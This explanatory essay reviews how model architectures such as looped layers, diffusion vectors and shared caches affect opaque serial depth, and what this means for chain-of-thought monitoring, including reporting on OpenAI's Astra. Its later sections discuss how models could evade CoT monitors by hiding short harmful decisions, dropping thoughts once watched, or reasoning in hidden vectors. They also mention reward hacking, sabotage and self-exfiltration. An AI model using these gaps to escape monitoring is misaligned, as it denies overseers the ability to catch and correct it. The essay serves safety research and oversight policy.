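By this measure, no open model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000 steps. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and scale models in the usual way, depth should rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

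DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of two recent models with unusually high counts for their number of layers. Each of its 61 layers runs an iterative normalisation procedure twice, which adds 200 steps per layer and 12,200 in total. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can hardly contain any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their measure.

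They take the high count of Kimi K3 more seriously. Some of its layers carry a hidden memory from token to token, but the updates to this memory can be combined in groups, much as small transformers combine neighbouring rearrangements, so the depth grows far more slowly than the length of the text. Older recurrent networks generally don't allow this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues count at least one more step for every token these networks read.

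### DiffusionGemma under two rules

A Google model called DiffusionGemma shows how much the count depends on what people consider readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, explain that it writes a whole block of text at once. It starts with random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 passes. Between passes it keeps the current tokens and also one vector for each position:

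$$s = \sum_v p_v\, e_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $e_v$ is its embedding. If the model gives "river" a probability of 60% and "lake" 40%, the vector is a 60:40 mixture of the two embeddings. This lets the model pass on both options, while an ordinary model has to write one of them.

Engels and colleagues used the automatic program to count the steps with and without assuming that these vectors are readable. DiffusionGemma is based on the ordinary model Gemma 4 26B A4B.

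| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 |

The same DiffusionGemma network is thus either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as the ordinary model. The higher figure assumes all 48 passes, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which Engels and colleagues say would reduce the figure to about a third.

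They then tested whether the vectors contain anything beyond guesses about the text. When they let only the eight most probable tokens at each position contribute, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests. On 800 user prompts, the tokens with substantial probability mostly matched or resembled the final text at or near that position. This is fairly good evidence that people could read the vectors in this model. However, the eight-token test left those tokens' probabilities unchanged, which could carry information that a list of the tokens would not reveal.

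Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, the vectors are unreadable whatever the results of such tests, because pretraining included no mixtures of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept similar mixtures as readable in a model whose training is otherwise unchanged. A rule based on tests fits the present model better, but further training could change the result. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive reinforcement learning on final results might make the vectors much harder to read.

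In the Gemma 4 family, the mixture-of-experts model has a higher count than the larger 31B model, with 21,235 steps against 13,750. This casts doubt on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks for each token, have a lower depth than other models. Their example had a count of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had only 28 layers instead of 48.

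### More steps from the same weights

Looping layers increases depth without adding weights. If the whole stack runs $k$ times before each token, opaque serial depth is $k$ times as high. For example, a 40-layer stack that runs twice has the same available depth as an 80-layer stack that runs once, but stores half as many layers.

Looping also lets the model use facts stored in layers it has already run. If it identifies John Lennon in layer 30 but stores the fact of his marriage in layer 12, it can retrieve his wife's name when layer 12 runs again in the second loop. If the storage account is right, this is why sharing weights between layers helps small networks combine facts.

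Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter looped language model called Huginn. Two of its eight layers process the input, four form the loop and two produce the output. The number of loops varied at random in training and averaged 32, which gives a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. With 64 loops, the depth would be 260.

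Huginn solved none of the GSM8K maths problems with a single loop and 35% or 42% with 32 loops, depending on the grading rule. The model wrote out its reasoning in this test, so the gain doesn't directly measure longer hidden chains. At an earlier stage of training, the looped model solved about 9% to 10% of the problems, while an otherwise identical model without loops solved about 2%. The looped model also did far more computation per token, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of sequential computation from the benefit of more computation.

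On difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but kept rising up to about 32 loops when the prompt included 25 to 50 worked examples. The model apparently uses more depth when it has more text to work with.

Geiping and colleagues also let the model stop once another loop barely changed its prediction. It ran 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school maths, so the number of loops is not a simple measure of difficulty.

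Later models have used fewer loops. The September 2026 post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of published loop counts that an AI model compiled for its author. In small experiments, researchers have looped four-layer networks up to 12 times, while another group's standard looped design got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. Among larger models, Ouro (2025) uses four loops and the 20-billion-parameter Loopie (2026) uses two. Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) also uses two, because its developers found that a third brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

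A model with fewer loops can still have more depth if each loop contains more layers. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layers per token, which is more than Huginn reaches with 32 loops of four layers.

### How a shared cache can lengthen the chain

An ordinary transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with a column for each token from left to right and a row for each layer from bottom to top. Information can move up within a column. Attention can also carry it to a column further right, but this moves it up a row as well. Information returns to the bottom only when the model writes a token. A model with 80 rows can therefore apply at most 80 layers in series before it writes a token, however many columns the grid has. Looping layers adds rows, which raises this limit, but information still can't return to the bottom without a written token.

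Some ways of saving memory break this pattern. A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A looped model normally has a separate cache entry for each loop, but Geiping and colleagues also tried sharing one entry among several loops.

Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but has room for only five entries per token. Loop 6 then overwrites the entry from loop 1, loop 7 overwrites the one from loop 2, and so on. The next token's first loop reads what the previous token stored in its sixth, so the information moves right and down in the grid. It can then climb five loops in the new column and drop down again at the next token. Separate entries would limit the chain to ten loops, but shared entries would allow a chain of about 5,000 loops over 1,000 tokens, even if the words the model writes along the way are filler.

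Geiping and colleagues point out that sharing the cache between loops makes the computation deeper than the number of loops, and Sheffield and colleagues count its depth as growing in proportion to the number of tokens. Sharing did not lower Huginn's score on a conversation benchmark, even though the model had not been trained for it, but this doesn't show that Huginn can use the longer path for reasoning. Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers also tried sharing the cache, got worse results and released the model with separate entries for each loop.

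The longer chain may exist only while the model is writing. Models usually process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so every token finishes loop 1 before any token starts loop 2. During its first loop, a token therefore can't read results from another token's later loops. A shared cache would do little to lengthen the chain in a model that has to answer immediately, unless the model processes the prompt one token at a time.

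Other designs more directly remove the need to write words. A model with a continuous chain of thought feeds its final hidden vector back in as the next input, so each hidden step adds a full forward pass to the path. With 1,000 such steps, its opaque serial depth would be 1,000 times that of an ordinary model.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

On September 1, 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune that the technique applies to part of the model's architecture. The report alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

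Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours. He called the reporting confused and said that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This neither confirms nor denies that Astra loops its layers. Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses it to some extent. Pachocki also promised more details about the architecture. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still wrote only that reporting suggests Astra uses looping.

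If "depth" covers the whole response, Pachocki's statement rules out a model that reasons through thousands of hidden passes. If "depth" refers to a single token, the statement doesn't rule out a shared cache, which would allow much longer chains across tokens.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also imprecise because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. OpenAI's later models may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. If one pass through Astra's layers is half as deep as GPT-4, for example, four loops would make it twice as deep as GPT-4.

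Greenblatt objected that the statement describes only the current setting. Astra could have a "dial" for the number of loops, which OpenAI keeps low now and could easily turn up. This is possible in principle, since Huginn can run 64 loops after training that rarely used so many. Other looped models become unpredictable when run for more loops than they were trained on, so a higher setting might not make Astra better.

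### Explanations for Astra's gains

Astra's scores without written reasoning rose much more than a twofold increase in depth would suggest. In the first version of LatentMathBench, Astra handled calculations seven times as long as GPT-4 could. If each layer performs one calculation step, doubling the depth should only double the length of the calculations a model can handle.

Shortcuts explain part of the difference, but when the benchmark's author made shortcuts harder, Astra still handled calculations about three times as long as the other models did.

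Doubling depth could produce a threefold gain if a model needs many of its layers for other work. Suppose a 100-layer model uses 50 layers to process its input and prepare its output, which leaves 50 for the calculation. Doubling the total to 200 would leave 150, three times as many. This explanation fits looped designs such as Huginn well, because they repeat only the middle layers. For a sevenfold gain, though, the original model would have to use about 83 of its 100 layers for other work, which seems too many.

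Merging further weakens the link between depth and chain length. In the idealised doubling construction for lookups in the prompt, one more layer doubles the number of hops a model can follow. For tasks of this kind, a small increase in depth, or better use of existing depth, could explain almost any gain. Training can make a large difference, since small networks often fail to learn chains that would easily fit in their layers.

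Data from other models suggest that extra layers could account for much of the improvement in maths. Gould, Ward and colleagues, who estimated the no-CoT time horizons of earlier models, also ran experiments with open models. According to the same post on Astra's architecture, these suggest that a model's horizon doubles with only about 1.3 times as many layers. The UK AI Security Institute's estimates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 8.6, or about 3.1 doublings. By this rule, Astra would need about 2.3 times as many layers as Sol, which is within the range Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But the open-model experiments had several confounders, and repeating a layer may help less than adding a new one.

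A November 2026 study by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity in the base model and with some changes to the architecture. Lower perplexity means better prediction of text, which developers can achieve with more parameters, data or compute without adding depth.

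If the reporting is right, looping probably helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The most direct test, which only OpenAI can currently do, would be to run Astra with different numbers of loops and see which scores change.

### Whether a limit in the hundreds constrains much

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating a moderate depth limit as reassuring. He predicted that OpenAI would defend looping by saying that Astra still writes tokens regularly, with only a shallow circuit between them. Irving had asked experts in circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and he reports that they agreed a depth limit has to be very low to rule out much. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound", presumably meaning hundreds of layers, since even small models exceed a few hundred elementary steps.

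The theory of merging supports his view. In the same doubling construction, 100 layers are enough for $2^{98}$ hops, far more than any text could contain. A limit of a few hundred layers therefore excludes few tasks of realistic size, unless their steps can't be merged.

Trained models fall far short of these constructions. Subramani found that even Astra becomes unreliable after about four or five hops when a hop needs a rare fact. Facts in the weights are hard to merge, and models don't always learn to merge even when they could. Irving's objection is about what a given depth permits, but these tests measure what current models have learned to do with it, so better training could narrow the gap without adding layers.

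A numerical limit also needs a fixed counting method. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed treating a model as relying mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger counted about 400 operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so the limit would allow 250 consecutive passes. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 12,288 numbers per position and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives it a depth of 8,064, so the same limit would allow only 12 passes.

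## What limited serial depth means for monitoring written reasoning

The limit on hidden serial steps matters for AI safety because developers try to catch misbehaviour by reading what models write before they act. Korbak and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks, a transformer has to write down some of its reasoning. A *CoT monitor* is an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or investigate. For example, some models that exploited flaws in their training tasks wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Developers often reward only the final result in training, which puts little direct pressure on a model to make its reasoning look harmless.

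### The necessity argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Some tasks take more serial steps than fit into a forward pass.
2. A transformer can return results from later layers to earlier ones only by writing tokens, so it has to write down intermediate results to solve these tasks.
3. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand what they write.
4. The most dangerous behaviours, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to another computer, require planning that takes this many steps.

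If all four are true, a monitor can see part of the reasoning behind the worst behaviours, but not necessarily all of it. The argument applies only to ordinary transformers, not to models that feed hidden vectors back into their lower layers.

### Necessity and habit

Models also write out reasoning that they don't need. Claude Opus 4.5 can solve many competition maths problems immediately, so when it writes out a solution to one of these, it does so out of habit. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, and they don't consider it a robust basis for monitoring. A model might stop writing down some thoughts if it learned that developers read them, or if training penalised long chains of thought. Reasoning that the model needs to write down should survive such changes, because the model couldn't solve the task without it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much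 of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity rather than habit.

Training can also make chains of thought more useful to monitors. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training objective that did this, including in models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor. It is not yet clear how well the improvement survives further training.

Researchers can test whether a model needs written reasoning by making it answer without any. By this test, GPT-4o needed written reasoning for most of Yang and colleagues' two-hop questions. But GPT-4o has far more than two layers, so the need came from what it had learned rather than a lack of layers. A better-trained model with the same number of layers might not need to write.

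### Hard tasks with shallow solutions

Given standard conjectures, the first premise is true in theory for long enough inputs, but it's hard to tell which realistic tasks it covers. A task that takes a person many steps may have a parallel solution that takes only a few, as the doubling construction shows.

Planning may be one of the tasks without a shallow solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of Markov decision processes, in which a planner chooses a series of actions with partly random outcomes to maximise total reward. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuits of reasonable size and logarithmic depth can solve all such problems. They suggest that a network of limited depth would therefore struggle to do much planning in a forward pass. This supports the argument, since many of the feared behaviours require planning. But the result concerns finding the best plan in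 the hardest cases, and a model may only need a fairly good plan in an ordinary one.

Current models fail at much shorter chains of unwritten reasoning than the theory allows, so for now they have to write out their reasoning for many more tasks than the theory requires. This gap can shrink without any change in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains models to do several steps of a written chain of thought within one forward pass. The rise in no-CoT time horizons from GPT-5.5 to Astra suggests that Astra has to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks than earlier models did.

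### Written steps that are unclear or incomplete

Even when a model has to write something down, people may not understand it. Shah and Farquhar point out in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that the necessity argument shows only that relevant information must be in the chain of thought. Whether people can read it depends on how closely the model still follows the language of its pretraining text. Extensive reinforcement learning on final results could move the model away from that language, because only the model needs to understand its notes.

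There are already signs that written reasoning can be hard to follow. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) cite an OpenAI report that printed "plain-language interpretations" next to misbehaving agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers could not easily follow the original. They propose that developers rate legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model that the developers have calibrated against human ratings.

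Text can also be legible and leave out what matters, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures coverage separately from legibility. Suppose a model is choosing a supplier and writes, "Supplier A costs less over five years, so choose A." The reader learns the result of the comparison but not which costs the model counted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly say of their own measure that a readable step gives a snapshot of part of the computation and falls far short of explaining the whole procedure.

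Davies and Bearman warn that a model's written reasoning may only support hidden computation. Filler tokens are the extreme case, since a row of dots can improve a model's answers without showing how it reached them. But filler tokens add only parallel computation. If a task takes more serial steps than a forward pass can perform, the text must contain intermediate results. It needs only the results that later steps depend on, so the model could still leave out its reasons for doing the task in a particular way.

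Researchers can test whether a model relies on its chain of thought by deleting or changing some of the written steps and seeing whether the answer changes. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that a model can pass such a test without having written down all the relevant computation.

### Short hidden reasoning

A depth limit applies to the longest chain of hidden serial steps, not to the total amount of hidden computation. A response of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 forward passes, but its opaque serial depth is still that of one pass. By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, this holds even if the model saves written notes for later or exchanges written messages with other models.

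Many short computations can do harm together even if none is long. For example, a model that screens 1,000 job applications might slightly favour graduates of one university. Each judgement might take only a few hidden steps, and none depends on the others. The written reasons could all sound sensible even though the overall effect is large. But if each decision had to build on the hidden results of the one before, the chain would soon run out of layers and have to continue in text.

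The reasoning that a monitor most needs to see may also be short. A model might need pages of reasoning to get a program to work but only a step or two to choose a version with a flaw. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that, even on a hard task, the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. They leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, but that others are less likely to, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes decisions.

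The argument's most serious weakness is probably that no practical limit on depth would prevent a model from making a two-step decision without writing it down. Harmless-looking reasoning on an easy task is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Why hard tasks still bring out written steps

The best reply comes from *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025), which tested the necessity argument experimentally. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the study used tasks that models do well only with a chain of thought, and looked for prompts that would let a model do the task without the monitor noticing what it was meant to detect. The models struggled to do this.

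The result also helps explain why other studies have found written reasoning unreliable. According to Shah and Farquhar, chains of thought that misrepresent a model's reasoning are common mainly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text to get the answer. A model can make up a justification for an answer it already has, but on a hard task it has to use what it writes. (Shah also co-authored the experiment and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper.)

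The experiment tested what models from 2025 could do and doesn't establish a limit of the architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a capable enough model, with suitable training, would eventually succeed on such tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. We would expect this pattern from the necessity argument, but the argument becomes less reassuring as models improve, because more tasks will then need little written reasoning.

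### Why a loose limit is still useful

A limit on serial depth can't show that a particular dangerous task requires written reasoning, so Geoffrey Irving's objection that a limit in the hundreds of layers rules out little still holds. But the limit is useful for comparing designs, because even a rough count can distinguish a model with 20% more layers from one that takes 1,000 hidden steps before each word.

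Some designs have no fixed limit on hidden serial reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that stores activation vectors in a lasting memory. If the model can read them in a later conversation, work on them further and store the results, the hidden chain can keep growing across conversations.

Developers can calculate a model's serial depth before training it, when the design is easiest to change. The limit also holds however well the model is trained, whereas a test can show only what the model did on that test. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else being equal, developers favor architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until other methods give similar insight into models.

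### Disclosing hidden depth and no-CoT ability

Outsiders can't calculate the serial depth of a model whose architecture is secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the rough range of opaque serial depth across their most capable models. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. Internal prototypes would be included because a company can abandon a design more easily at that stage. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They wouldn't have to see the architecture, since employee interviews and a whistleblower channel could be enough.

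Redwood Research suggests no-CoT ability, meaning how well a model performs without written reasoning, as an additional or alternative measure. A company would estimate how much a new design or training method raises a model's general capability score with and without written reasoning. If the score without written reasoning rose unusually fast compared with past models, the new design or method might be moving reasoning out of the text. Ward and colleagues also want companies to track no-CoT time horizons.

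Neither measure can replace the other, because a change can affect one and not the other:

| Change to a model | Opaque serial depth | Score without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It learns to do several written steps in one forward pass | Same | Higher |
| It runs all its layers twice | About double | Higher if it learns to use the extra steps |
| Its loops share a cache | Grows with the length of the text | Possibly the same, because the longer chain may exist only while it writes |
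| Its chain of thought becomes garbled | Same | Same |

Serial depth is the number of sequential steps an architecture permits, so calculating it can give a warning before a model learns to use its extra steps. A no-CoT test measures what the model has learned, but the score can also reflect memorised answers and parallel work, and the test can miss abilities that the prompt fails to bring out. The last row shows why companies would also have to examine the written reasoning itself. Redwood Research proposes that companies share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own experiments. It also wants each company to publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability when choosing an architecture.

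Korbak and colleagues had already asked developers in 2025 to publish monitorability results and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. TNW (2026) pointed out that Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt, who disagreed publicly over Astra, were both co-authors.

Davies and Bearman looked at what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind currently disclose. They chose five indicators from 21 candidates: outside access to the chain of thought and the basic architecture, the legibility of the text, its faithfulness to the model's reasoning, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much reading the text helps monitors. Each indicator has been reported by at least one company, but no company reports all five. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare.

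Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. Competitors could train their own models on published chains of thought, and Anthropic has said that sharing details of its architectures carries "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". The Frontier Model Forum advises against making internal chains of thought public, because companies might then feel pressure to clean them up. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. They also doubt that publicity alone will preserve monitorability, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway.
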